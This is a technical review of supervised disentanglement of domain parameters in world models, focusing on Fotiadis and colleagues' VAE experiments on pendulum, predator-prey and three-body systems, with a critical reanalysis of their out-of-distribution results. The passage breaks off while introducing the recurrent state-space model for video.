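# Supervised disentanglement of domain parameters in generative world models, and its effect on prediction outside the training distribution

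## World models, domain parameters and prediction outside the training range

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment will change, based on past observations and, where there is an agent, the agent's actions. Ha and Schmidhuber popularised the term with *World Models* (2018). They trained neural networks on recordings of game environments, trained an agent entirely inside the networks' simulation, and then moved the agent back into the real game. Researchers in robotics and video generation have since adopted the idea. The core of the definition in the survey *World Models* (2026) is still a learned representation of an environment's dynamics that supports prediction, simulation and decision-making.

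World models tend to predict well in conditions that resemble their training data and poorly in others. The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) reports a finding by Kang and colleagues that larger video models fitted the training distribution perfectly but still failed outside it. The model in *ACWM-Phys* (2026) still tracked rigid cubes accurately in unfamiliar scenes, but it lost much more accuracy on deforming cloth, particles and control with many degrees of freedom.

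Some of these failures occur because a fixed property of the environment, such as gravity, the length of a pendulum or the friction of a floor, takes a value that it never took in training. Fotiadis, Lino and colleagues proposed a remedy, supervised disentanglement of domain parameters, in *Disentangled Generative Models for Robust Prediction of System Dynamics* (2023). Anyone who generates training data in a simulator knows the exact value of every such property. Their method uses these values during training to reserve some of the model's internal variables for the fixed properties, and leaves the remaining variables for the changing state. At test time the model isn't given the values and must infer them from its observations.

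### States and domain parameters

Fotiadis and colleagues describe a dynamical system by the equation

du/dt = F(u, ξ)

Here u is the state, the set of quantities that change within a trajectory. F is the law of motion. The symbol ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for the domain parameters, which stay fixed within a trajectory and vary between trajectories. For a simple pendulum the state consists of the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and the law is

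dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = −(g/ℓ) sin θ

with gravity g and length ℓ as the domain parameters. A recording of a longer pendulum obeys the same F with a different ξ.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, call ξ the context. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formally defines the context as constant within an episode, so any transition that would change it has probability zero. The same physical quantity can therefore be part of the state in one environment and a parameter in another. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery robot that crosses varied terrain. The mass of its load is context because it stays the same for the whole trip, while the friction under its wheels is part of the state because it changes along the way. On a uniform floor, friction would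 be a domain parameter too.

### Encoder, predictor and rollout

Many current world models forecast in a compressed code and not in raw pixels. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhysiCalWorld*, set out the usual arrangement. An encoder E turns each image o_t into a list of numbers z_t = E(o_t), the latent variables. A predictor f takes the latent variables and actions of the last K time steps and computes an estimate of the next latent variables, ẑ_{t+1}. A decoder can turn that estimate back into an image if anyone wants to look at it. (In some models the decoder makes the forecast itself, and then it is the predictor.)

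To forecast further ahead, the model adds ẑ_{t+1} to its inputs, drops the oldest entry and predicts again, a process called a rollout. An error at one step becomes part of the input to the next, so small errors can grow large.

A hidden parameter causes trouble before any rollout starts. An opaque bottle, in an example from Luo and colleagues, looks the same full or empty, yet the two respond differently to the same push. A model that must forecast from the image alone can only average. If training minimises squared error, the best available forecast is

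x̂_{t+1} = ∫ E[x_{t+1} | x_{≤t}, ξ] p(ξ | x_{≤t}) dξ

The prediction is an average of the correct forecasts for each value of ξ, weighted by how probable that value is given the observations so far and the mix of values in the training data. Values outside the training range get zero weight whatever the observations are, and longer training on the same range will not change that.

The alternative is to estimate ξ from the observations and use the estimate to forecast. Fotiadis and colleagues chose this approach because trajectories with different parameters diverge so widely that averaging over them works poorly.

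### The variational autoencoder

Their basic model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE's encoder outputs a probability distribution for each latent variable, where an ordinary encoder outputs a single value. The distribution is usually normal, with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j. The model then draws z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j, where ε_j is standard normal noise. Because z_j is a smooth function of μ_j and σ_j, gradient-based training can adjust both. The decoder takes the drawn z and outputs a distribution over the data x.

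Training maximises

L = E_{q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, p(x|z) the decoder's, and p(z) a prior, normally a standard normal distribution for each latent variable.

The term E_{q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] measures reconstruction, and is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original data given their code. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises departures from the prior. For a single latent variable the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). This is zero for a variable that ignores the data, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 for one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Using a latent variable to encode the data therefore helps only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the penalty. Kingma and Welling describe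 the KL term as a regulariser, which is a term added to the training objective to discourage a model from fitting accidental details of its data.

The log-probability that the model assigns to x, log p(x), equals the objective L plus another KL divergence, the one between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of z given x. A KL divergence is never negative, so L cannot exceed log p(x). This is why L is usually called the evidence lower bound.

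Fotiadis and colleagues adapted a VAE for forecasting by feeding the encoder the observations up to time t and replacing the reconstruction term with the log-probability of the next n observations. They weighted the KL term by an adjustable β and added a loss that ties chosen latent variables to the known parameters. They later added a similar loss to the recurrent state-space model, a video world model that carries its latent state from one frame to the next.

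### Disentanglement, and three uses of a known parameter

Researchers have no agreed definition of disentanglement, as *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) acknowledges. A common definition requires that a change in one latent variable correspond to a change in exactly one factor of variation. The factors that matter here are the domain parameters, which must occupy separate latent variables from the state.

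A disentangled code must represent each factor separately, which is a stronger requirement than containing the information. Suppose a model encodes two quantities a and b as z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b. Arithmetic recovers both, but each latent variable mixes the two. *Representation Learning* (2012) distinguishes disentanglement from invariance. An invariant code discards a factor, while a disentangled code keeps it and represents it separately. A model that predicts a pendulum's motion needs the pendulum's length, so it cannot discard that factor.

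Training without labels does not by itself determine which code a model learns (the identifiability problem). Knowing a parameter's value can help in several ways.

The domain parameters ξ can serve as a training target for latent variables, as in Fotiadis et al. A single network then infers ξ and the state and makes the forecast, and prediction errors also help train the encoder.

The domain parameter ξ can instead be an input to the model, an approach called parameter conditioning. The forecast takes the form f(past, ξ), with the true ξ supplied during both training and testing. Prasanna and colleagues supply physical properties such as gravity to a world model in this way. *Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) appends gravity to the action at every time step. Conditioning removes the need to infer ξ, so good results with it show that the predictor can use an unfamiliar value,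 but not whether an encoder could have found that value.

The parameter's value can also be used as a label to train a separate estimator. *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017) trains one network to estimate the parameters from a short history of states and actions, and another to control a robot given the state and the parameters. *Meta-Learning Dynamics Forecasting Using Task Inference* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2021) applies the same division to forecasting, training an encoder on known or approximate parameters first and a forecaster afterwards. Because the forecaster's errors are not used to train the encoder, they cannot turn its estimates into an encoding that only helps the forecaster fit the training data, but they cannot improve the estimates either.

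### Three kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers several situations that differ greatly in difficulty. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) separates them in experiments on images.

- **Interpolation:** the test uses unseen values inside the training range. Schott and colleagues leave regular gaps in the training values and test in the gaps.
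- **Extrapolation:** the test uses values outside the range, for example large objects after training on small and medium ones.
- **Composition:** every value is familiar, but the combination is new.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with friction and gravity in arbitrary units. In some training environments, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, and a test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation. The survey also notes that the training design makes these tests hard, because the two properties never vary together and the data contain no examples of their joint effect.

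Extrapolation depends on how much variation the training data contain. *DreamSAC* (2026) uses two protocols. In the first, training environments come from the lower 80% of a range of masses, dampings and frictions, and test environments come from the upper 20%. In the second, the model trains at a single standard setting and is tested at others, such as 1.5 times normal gravity. Supervised disentanglement cannot help under the second protocol, because a latent variable cannot learn to track a parameter from labels that never change.

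Success on one kind of shift does not imply success on another. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) gave a frozen world model examples of interaction with a new environment. Going from no examples to the largest set raised accuracy from 31.6% to 69.3% on unseen pairs of familiar mechanisms in a grid world, and from 11.7% to 32.9% in a continuous task with unseen strengths of force. The tasks and the measures of accuracy differ, so these figures cannot be used to rank the two kinds of shift. They do show that a paper reporting "generalisation to unseen dynamics" needs to specify which kind it tested.

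### A pendulum forecast

For small swings, where sin θ is close to θ, a pendulum's period is T = 2π√(ℓ/g). A pendulum 1 metre long, with g = 9.8 m/s², has a period of about 2.01 seconds. If a model overestimates the length by 4%, its predicted period is about 2% too long, because the period depends on the square root of the length and √1.04 is about 1.02. The prediction falls behind by about 0.04 seconds per full swing, which would be hard to notice on a plot of the first few swings. After 25 full swings the lag is about half a cycle, and the model predicts that the bob is at the left end of its arc when it is actually at the right.

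This growing lag also makes prediction error hard to interpret. When the forecast is half a cycle out, it has twice the error of a model that predicts the bob hanging motionless at the bottom. After about 50 swings, the forecast lags by a whole cycle and matches the real motion again, though the model is as wrong as before. Error at a single late moment is therefore a poor measure of the model's accuracy, and an average over a long rollout can make a model look better merely because its predictions are damped towards the middle.

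Only the ratio g/ℓ appears in the equation. Double both gravity and length, and with the same starting angle and velocity every later angle stays the same. A test set can thus lie outside the training range in g and in ℓ and still contain no angular motion that the training set lacked. (Video is different in one respect, since the length of the rod is visible.)

Measuring time in units of √(ℓ/g) reduces the equation to θ'' = −sin θ, which has no parameters. Pendulums released from rest at the same angle therefore follow the same curve whatever their length, only stretched in time. A model that had learned the curve and the rule for stretching it could reuse the law to forecast a pendulum of any length.

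However, training does not force a network to learn the right rule. Suppose training lengths run from 1.0 to 1.5 metres, and the network replaces the square root with a straight line that agrees with it at both ends. Inside the range, the line is never wrong by more than about 0.5%. At 3 metres, even with the correct value of ℓ, it overestimates the period by nearly 10%, and the forecast is half a cycle out after about six swings.

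### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis behind supervised disentanglement is that a model which infers ξ explicitly can reuse one learned law across values of ξ. Fotiadis and colleagues argue for this using the example of a pendulum. When the pendulum's length and starting conditions are known, only measurement noise makes its future uncertain, but when the length is unknown, the forecast has to cover every length that might have produced the observations. Separate latent variables for the length and the motion give the decoder the same structure as the problem with a known length. Wang and colleagues similarly conjecture that a model using their two-stage method, which first infers which system it is predicting, should not need the training range to be covered as evenly and should adapt to systems that never appeared in it.

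This works outside the training range only if the encoder still produces the right ξ and the predictor still applies the right law to it. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on forecast error with separate terms for the encoder, the predictor and the distance between the training systems and the new one. Low training error means that the encoder and predictor are accurate on familiar systems, but they may still fail on new ones. The encoder is a particular concern because Schott and colleagues found that image models, including those trained on labels, tend to shift their estimates of unfamiliar values towards the training average.

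The label may instead act as an ordinary regulariser, improving prediction everywhere by reducing overfitting, without the model reusing any law. In an earlier version of the study, *Disentangled Generative Models for Robust Dynamical System Prediction*, Fotiadis, Hu and colleagues (2021) suggest that the model performs a "soft" identification of the system "which acts as a regularizer". They also suggest that the forecast may come to depend on the extracted parameters, much as a numerical simulation does. The 2023 version again mentions reduced overfitting as a possible reason for the gains on video.

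A plain regulariser should cut error by roughly the same proportion inside and outside the training range, whereas reuse of a law should give an advantage that widens with distance from the range. A widening advantage is still only weak evidence for reuse, because a model that has overfitted to its training parameters will also do worst far from them, and any cure for overfitting would help most there. A better test is to change only the latent variable that encodes the pendulum's length. If the model reuses the law, the predicted period should scale with the square root of the length. The regulariser explanation gives no reason to expect this, especially at lengths absent from the training data.

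## Labelled latents in three simulated systems

Fotiadis and colleagues first tested supervised disentanglement on three simulated systems: a pendulum, a predator-prey model, and three bodies moving under gravity. The models receive noisy measurements of the state itself, so only the domain parameters are hidden. (A separate experiment in the same paper uses video, where the model must work out the state as well.)

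### The systems and their parameter ranges

For the pendulum, Fotiadis and colleagues keep gravity fixed and vary only the length, because the motion depends on the ratio g/ℓ alone. Each pendulum starts at rest, at a random angle between 10° and 170°.

The predator-prey model uses the Lotka–Volterra equations,

dx/dt = αx − βxy, dy/dt = κxy − γy

where x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ, while β and κ set how much each encounter costs the prey and benefits the predators. (The paper writes δ for κ, but δ is also its symbol for a weight in the training loss.)

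The three bodies move in a plane according to

dv_i/dt = K₁ Σ_j m_j r_ij/|r_ij|³, dx_i/dt = K₂ v_i

where x_i and v_i are the position and velocity of body i, and r_ij is the vector from body i to body j. The domain parameters are the three masses and one constant. The paper's text gives K₁ as the constant that varies, but its list of datasets has K₂.

Every predator-prey simulation starts from the same populations, and every three-body simulation starts from the same positions and velocities. Apart from noise, trajectories within each system therefore differ only because their parameters differ.

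| System | Parameters | Training, validation and test | OOD-Easy | OOD-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | ℓ (metres) | 1.0–1.5 | 1.5–1.6 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Lotka–Volterra | α, κ | 1.95–2.05 | 1.94–2.06 | 1.93–2.07 |
| | β | 0.95–1.05 | 0.94–1.06 | 0.93–1.07 |
| | γ | 3.95–4.05 | 3.94–4.06 | 3.93–4.07 |
| Three bodies | K₂, m₁, m₂, m₃ | 1.95–2.05 | 1.94–2.06 | 1.93–2.07 |

For the Lotka–Volterra and three-body systems, OOD-Easy excludes every parameter combination that lies wholly inside the training ranges, and OOD-Hard also excludes those wholly inside the OOD-Easy ranges. At least one parameter is therefore always outside its training range, but the others may be inside theirs. If the parameters are drawn uniformly, an average of 1.3 of the four fall outside the training range in OOD-Easy, and 1.7 in OOD-Hard.

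These shifts are mild. No parameter falls outside its training range by more than a fifth of the range's width. For Lotka–Volterra and the three-body system, that is at most about 2% of the parameter's value.

For the pendulum, OOD-Easy and OOD-Hard extend equally far beyond the training range, OOD-Easy towards longer pendulums and OOD-Hard towards shorter ones. Fotiadis and colleagues count the shorter pendulums as hard because they swing faster. Periods are up to about 3% longer than any in training in OOD-Easy, and up to about 5% shorter in OOD-Hard.

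### The training loss

Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

J = E_q[ Σ |x − x̂| + δ Σ_{i≤k} |z_i − ξ̂_i| ] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x̂ is the forecast, k is the number of domain parameters, and ξ̂_i is the i-th parameter after rescaling. The expectation is over the latent variables that the encoder draws.

The first term is the absolute prediction error. It follows from giving the decoder a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a normal distribution and has heavier tails. In preliminary runs, absolute error worked better than squared error.

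The label term, with weight δ, ties the first k latent variables to the k parameters. Each parameter is rescaled by its smallest and largest training values:

ξ̂ = (ξ − ξ_min) / (ξ_max − ξ_min)

Without rescaling, the labels and the prior would conflict, because the prior draws every latent variable towards 0, while the predators' death rate γ is close to 4. A latent variable with a mean of 4 incurs a KL penalty of ½ × 4² = 8 from its mean alone, compared with at most ½ for a mean between 0 and 1. How much this matters depends on β. An example command in the paper's code repository, *sd vae*, sets β to one millionth and δ to 0.1, and at those settings the prior has little effect.

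The idea of a label term comes from work on images. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) also rescaled its targets to run from 0 to 1. It passed each latent variable through a logistic function, which maps any number into that interval, and measured the mismatch with cross-entropy, a loss normally used for probabilities. This gave much better results than squared error. However, the output of a logistic function can never leave the interval, which is a drawback for extrapolation. Under the linear scaling, a latent variable can take values outside it, such as 1.2 for a pendulum of 1.6 metres or −0.2 for one of 0.9 metres.

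The label term applies to the sampled value z_i, not just its mean, so it also penalizes noise. Even when the mean is exactly right, the expected mismatch is about 0.8σ. However, the loss does not prevent the unlabelled latent variables from also encoding the parameters. The KL term penalizes this duplication, but only slightly when β is tiny.

The objective printed in the 2023 paper has a sign error. The objective is meant to be maximised, and its KL term correctly carries a minus sign, but its label term carries a plus. As printed, it would reward the model for moving the labelled latents away from the parameters. Locatello and colleagues' printed objective has the same error. A likely source is the general formula in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic, 2018), which adds regularisers to a loss that training minimises. The 2021 preprint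 of the study has the label term right, and the trained latents do move with the parameters, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

The paper describes the mismatch as absolute error in the main text and as the Euclidean distance between the two lists of values in the appendix. These are the same for the pendulum, which has one parameter.

### Training and selection

Fotiadis and colleagues compared five methods: a plain VAE, a supervised VAE, a deterministic autoencoder (the same kind of network without the random draw or the KL term), a supervised version of that autoencoder, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time. Each system had 8,000 trajectories in the training set and 1,000 in each of the other sets.

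Early runs varied greatly with the training settings, so the team trained 1,200 models with different settings. Each method had 72 models on the pendulum, 72 on Lotka–Volterra and 96 on the three bodies, so that none had the advantage of more attempts. The reported errors are averages over the models with the lowest error on the validation set, whose parameters come from the training range. The results table uses the best five models, although the text mentions the best three.

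Most models take in 50 time steps and output the next 10, so a forecast of 800 steps needs 80 passes. The encoder infers the parameters again on each pass, and after the first few passes its input consists entirely of the model's own predictions. Nothing in the rollout keeps the inferred parameters constant, although the true ones are constant throughout a trajectory.

### Prediction errors

The table shows the mean absolute error over 800 steps.

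| Method | Pendulum: test | Easy | Hard | Lotka–Volterra: test | Easy | Hard | Three bodies: test | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.829 | 1.318 | 1.985 | diverged | diverged | diverged | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.099 |
| Autoencoder | 0.635 | 1.097 | 1.420 | 0.103 | 0.140 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.093 |
| Supervised autoencoder | 0.687 | 1.088 | 1.442 | 0.104 | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
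| VAE | 0.673 | 1.128 | 1.386 | 0.104 | 0.142 | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.089 |
| Supervised VAE | 0.443 | 0.819 | 1.185 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.080 |

The supervised VAE has the lowest error in every column. Fotiadis and colleagues take its lower error on the out-of-distribution sets to indicate that disentangling domain parameters helps generalisation.

However, its proportional lead over the plain VAE is largest on parameters from the training distribution. On the pendulum, supervision cuts the error by 34% on the test set, 27% on OOD-Easy and 15% on OOD-Hard. On the three-body system, it cuts the error by 20%, 17% and 10%. On Lotka–Volterra the reductions are about 4%, 3% and 2.5%, but this decline could be a rounding artefact, since errors are rounded to three decimals and the gap is 0.004 on all three sets.

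Neither reuse of one law nor plain regularisation fits the pendulum and three-body results. Reuse should have widened the lead outside the training range, and regularisation should have kept it roughly constant.

Work on image classifiers offers a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that error on familiar data predicted error on unfamiliar data better than any other measure taken on familiar data, and recommends adjusting robustness comparisons for this error. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes an adjustment in which researchers fit a trend between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy across baseline models, then count only a new model's unfamiliar accuracy above that trend as robustness.

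The error table has too few baselines for a proper trend, but the plain VAE can serve as a rough one. Its pendulum error grows by a factor of 1.68 from the test set to OOD-Easy and 2.06 to OOD-Hard. At the same factors, the supervised VAE's error would have reached 0.74 and 0.91, but it reached 0.82 and 1.19. In the other two systems, the supervised VAE's error also grows by a larger factor than the plain VAE's on both OOD sets, though the difference is slight on Lotka–Volterra.

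On the hard sets, the two models' errors rise by about the same absolute amount. The plain VAE's error rises by 0.71 on the pendulum and the supervised VAE's by 0.74. The rises are 0.029 and 0.032 on the three-body system, and both are 0.055 on Lotka–Volterra. Supervision clearly reduces the rise only on the pendulum's OOD-Easy set, where it is 0.38 for the supervised VAE and 0.46 for the plain one. By these measures, supervision mostly improves prediction everywhere, and little of its benefit is specific to unfamiliar parameters.

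The pendulum errors on OOD-Hard may barely reflect real differences in what the models have learned, because both VAEs forecast poorly there. If the table averages the angle in radians and the angular velocity in radians per second, a model that always predicted a motionless pendulum would have an error of roughly 1.5 on the test set and 1.7 on OOD-Hard. On OOD-Hard, the plain VAE's error of 1.39 is about 80% of the motionless model's, and the supervised VAE's 1.19 is about 70%. Errors over a shorter horizon are more informative.

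### The 2021 preprint

Fotiadis and colleagues reported such errors in the October 2021 preprint, measured over the first 200 steps. For the pendulum, that is two seconds, or about one full swing. They compared two supervised VAEs. One matched the latent variables to the raw parameter values. The other first stretched and shifted each latent variable so that the interval from 0 to 1 covered the parameter's training range. The table gives the reduction in error relative to the plain VAE of the same version.

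| System | Version and labels | Test | OOD-Easy | OOD-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2023, scaled, 800 steps | 34% | 27% | 15% |
| | 2021, scaled, 200 steps | 24% | 26% | 6% |
| | 2021, unscaled, 200 steps | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| Lotka–Volterra | 2023, scaled, 800 steps | 4% | 3% | 2.5% |
| | 2021, scaled, 200 steps | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| | 2021, unscaled, 200 steps | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Three bodies | 2023, scaled, 800 steps | 20% | 17% | 10% |
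| | 2021, scaled, 200 steps | 5% | 5% | 22% |
| | 2021, unscaled, 200 steps | 3% | 7% | 22% |

The preprint describes the improvement as larger where the shift is greater. With unscaled labels, this holds for Lotka–Volterra and the three-body system. The three-body result is strong, with an OOD-Hard error of 0.0291 ± 0.0025 for the plain VAE and 0.0227 ± 0.0012 for the supervised one. The pattern does not hold for the pendulum, where the gain is smallest on the short, fast pendulums. Saturation cannot explain this, because even the plain VAE's error on those pendulums is only 0.28 after 200 steps.

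The three-body results point in opposite directions in the two versions, even when both use scaled labels. The difference in horizon could explain this, since small errors compound over 80 passes and could outweigh an early advantage. But the losses also differ. The 2021 loss measures the mismatch in the parameter's own units, while the 2023 loss measures it in units of the training range. For Lotka–Volterra and the three bodies, whose ranges are 0.1 wide, the same mismatch counts ten times as much in the 2023 loss at equal δ. Measuring errors at both horizons from a single set of trained models would show which difference matters.

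The preprint also reports that unscaled labels usually extrapolate better. Fotiadis and colleagues suggest that scaling ties the model to the training range because it uses the smallest and largest training values. Unscaled labels gave the lower error in four of the six OOD comparisons, tied in one and gave the higher error in one, while scaled labels gave the lower error on all three test sets. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Lotka–Volterra's OOD-Hard set, for instance, the errors were 0.0816 ± 0.0021 with unscaled labels and 0.0838 ± 0.0009 with scaled ones.

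The 2023 paper nevertheless uses linear scaling throughout, citing a small improvement. If the team measured that improvement on validation data, which contain only parameters from the training distribution, the comparison would have tended to favour scaling regardless of its effect on extrapolation.

A workshop poster from the same project, *Improving OOD prediction by disentangling ODE parameters from dynamics* (Fotiadis, Lino and colleagues, 2021), concludes that supervision lets VAEs "efficiently extrapolate" to new parameters. The preprint's three-body result offers some support for this conclusion, but the 2023 errors offer much less.

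### Where the parameters are in the code

Supervision might fail to improve extrapolation because it fails to disentangle the latent code. To check this, Fotiadis and colleagues computed five disentanglement scores, all of which Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) review in *Measuring Disentanglement*.

Three of the scores come from a regression model trained to predict the parameters from the latent variables. The regression gives each latent variable an importance for each parameter. Let p_ij be the share of parameter i's total importance that falls on latent variable j, and d the number of latent variables. The completeness of parameter i is

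C_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij log_d p_ij

The completeness score is 1 if only one latent variable contributes to predicting a parameter and 0 if all d contribute equally. The disentanglement score applies the same formula to each latent variable, using the shares of its importance that go to different parameters, and is 1 if the variable helps predict only one parameter. It is undefined when there is only one parameter, as on the pendulum. Informativeness measures how accurate the regression is.

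The other two scores measure the gap between the two latent variables most strongly related to a parameter. The attribute predictability score (SAP) is the difference between the two highest R² values, where R² is the share of the parameter's variance that a latent variable explains in a linear regression. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the difference between the two highest values of mutual information, a measure of dependence that also covers nonlinear relationships, divided by the parameter's entropy.

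| Score | Pendulum: VAE | Supervised | Lotka–Volterra: VAE | Supervised | Three bodies: VAE | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | – | – | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Informativeness | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SAP | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| MIG | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

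Supervision clearly reorganises the latent code for the pendulum and three-body systems, but does so less completely for Lotka–Volterra. The low mutual information gap (MIG) scores are not strong evidence against this. When Carbonneau and colleagues added noise to perfectly disentangled codes, scores based on mutual information fell quickly because the noise moved values into neighbouring bins.

The plain VAE's informativeness, 0.94 to 1.00, is more surprising because it implies that a model trained without labels already encodes nearly everything about the parameters, spread over many latent variables. Fotiadis and colleagues conclude that predictive models infer the parameters implicitly and that supervision makes this inference explicit. If so, the labels add little information to the latent code, and any benefit must come from making the code easier for the decoder to use.

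The informativeness score does not measure how easily a decoder can use the latents, because the regression behind it uses boosted decision trees. These can untangle complicated relationships that a decoder might handle badly, especially on unfamiliar values. *DCI-ES* (2022) extends this family of scores with a measure of how powerful a model must be to extract the factors from a code, which would test the claim about explicit inference more directly.

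There is also reason to doubt the perfect scores. Fotiadis and colleagues trained the trees on codes from the training set, and if they scored them on the same codes, memorisation would raise the result. A simpler check gives a less flattering picture. They calculated the correlation between each labelled latent variable and its parameter, ignoring the sign:

- Pendulum: 0.94 for length.
- Lotka–Volterra: 0.52 for α, 0.91 for β, 0.23 for γ and 0.82 for κ.
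- Three bodies: 0.84 for the constant, and 0.87, 0.87 and 0.85 for the masses.

The label term is meant to produce this linear relationship, but training largely failed to achieve it for γ. The correlation is 0.23, so the labelled latent variable accounts for only about 5% of the variance in γ (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

The narrow ranges may be the cause. Moving the prey's birth rate α from one end of its range to the other changes the number of prey by about 5% over a 50-step window, or 0.1 at the long-run average of two prey. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.05, which is a standard deviation of 0.22 per measurement, but the example command in the repository sets the standard deviation to 0.05. The effects of higher birth and higher predation also partly cancel out. However, *Disentangled State Space Representations* (Miladinović, Gondal and colleagues, 2019) almost fully recovered the parameters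 of a Lotka–Volterra system without labels.

Supervision reduces test error more in the systems with better labelled latents. The reduction is 34% on the pendulum, where the latents' average correlation is 0.94, 20% on the three bodies (0.86) and 4% on Lotka–Volterra (0.62). Three systems are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if supervision helps by improving parameter inference.

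Even with the pendulum's correlation of 0.94, a linear estimate of its length is typically off by about 5 centimetres, or 4%. Accurate inference would not be enough if the predictor handled unfamiliar values badly. Luo and colleagues found that a model given the true parameters still lost accuracy sharply when damping fell outside the training range.

The paper comes closest to testing the decoder in an interpolation experiment. Fotiadis and colleagues encoded 100 pendulums with lengths from 1.0 to 1.5 metres, all released from 90°, then replaced the codes with evenly spaced points on a straight line between the codes of the shortest and longest pendulums. Over 1,000 steps, the error was 0.29 with the original codes and 0.33 with the interpolated ones, so the decoder makes reasonable predictions from codes along this line. However, the experiment changed all four latent variables together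 and stayed within the training range, so it does not show that the labelled latent variable alone controls the period, or that it would do so for a pendulum of 1.6 metres.

### Deterministic autoencoders and unstable rollouts

Fotiadis and colleagues report that labels brought little if any improvement to a deterministic autoencoder, so labels probably don't help simply by making the parameters explicit. They suggest that probabilistic models are better at capturing variation in the data. Their results on two systems show the autoencoder's lack of improvement. On the pendulum, supervision raised its test error by 8% and changed its OOD errors by less than 2%, and on Lotka–Volterra it made almost no difference.

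On the three-body system, though, supervision cut the autoencoder's error by 17%, 15% and 10%, nearly the same as the VAE's 20%, 17% and 10%, so the benefit does not require the random draw. Fotiadis's thesis, *Disentanglement for improved data-driven modeling of dynamical systems* (2025), later applied supervision to U-Nets, a type of deep autoencoder, to predict water waves, and also reported better robustness.

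The best models also hide a problem with stability. The next table gives the share of all trained models whose forecasts diverged during testing.

| Method | Pendulum | Lotka–Volterra | Three bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 86% | 100% | 53% |
| Autoencoder | 42% | 14% | 50% |
| Supervised autoencoder | 69% | 29% | 58% |
| VAE | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| Supervised VAE | 2% | 48% | 9% |

For VAEs, supervision slightly improved stability on the pendulum and the three bodies. On Lotka–Volterra it raised the share of diverging models from 10% to 48%, in exchange for a 4% reduction in error among the best five. Supervised autoencoders were less stable than plain ones on every system. (The large gap between autoencoders and VAEs is harder to interpret, since on Lotka–Volterra only the VAEs had gradient clipping, a limit on the size of training updates that often prevents instability.)

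The paper does not explain the Lotka–Volterra failures. One possible cause is the repeated inference during the rollout. If the decoder relies on the labelled latents and the encoder estimates some of them badly, the error distorts the next ten steps, and the encoder makes its next estimate from those steps. Freezing the inferred parameters after the first pass would test this.

Some supervised VAEs diverge even when models are chosen by validation error. Among the five best models of each kind in the 2021 preprint, every VAE was stable on Lotka–Volterra's test and OOD-Easy sets. On OOD-Hard, two of the five VAEs with unscaled labels and three of the five with scaled labels diverged on at least one trajectory, while none of the plain VAEs did. The preprint still lists lower average errors for the supervised models on OOD-Hard, so the averages presumably leave out the diverged forecasts. The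 6% gain there therefore probably overstates the benefit of supervision.

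## The same supervision in a video model of a pendulum

For their video experiment, Fotiadis and colleagues replaced the VAE with a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which has to infer the pendulum's motion as well as its domain parameters from images.

### The recurrent state-space model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, designed the RSSM for agents that plan from camera images, and the Dreamer agents later adopted it. At each time step it has two sets of latent variables. The deterministic part, h_t, is the memory of a recurrent network, which computes it from the latent variables of the previous step. The stochastic part, s_t, is a random draw from a normal distribution, as in a VAE. For a pendulum that swings freely, with no actions, the model is

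h_t = f(h_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

s_t ~ q(s_t | h_t, o_t) while there are images o_t to encode

s_t ~ p(s_t | h_t) once the forecast begins

A decoder produces each frame from h_t and s_t together. In the original model h_t has 200 entries and s_t has 30.

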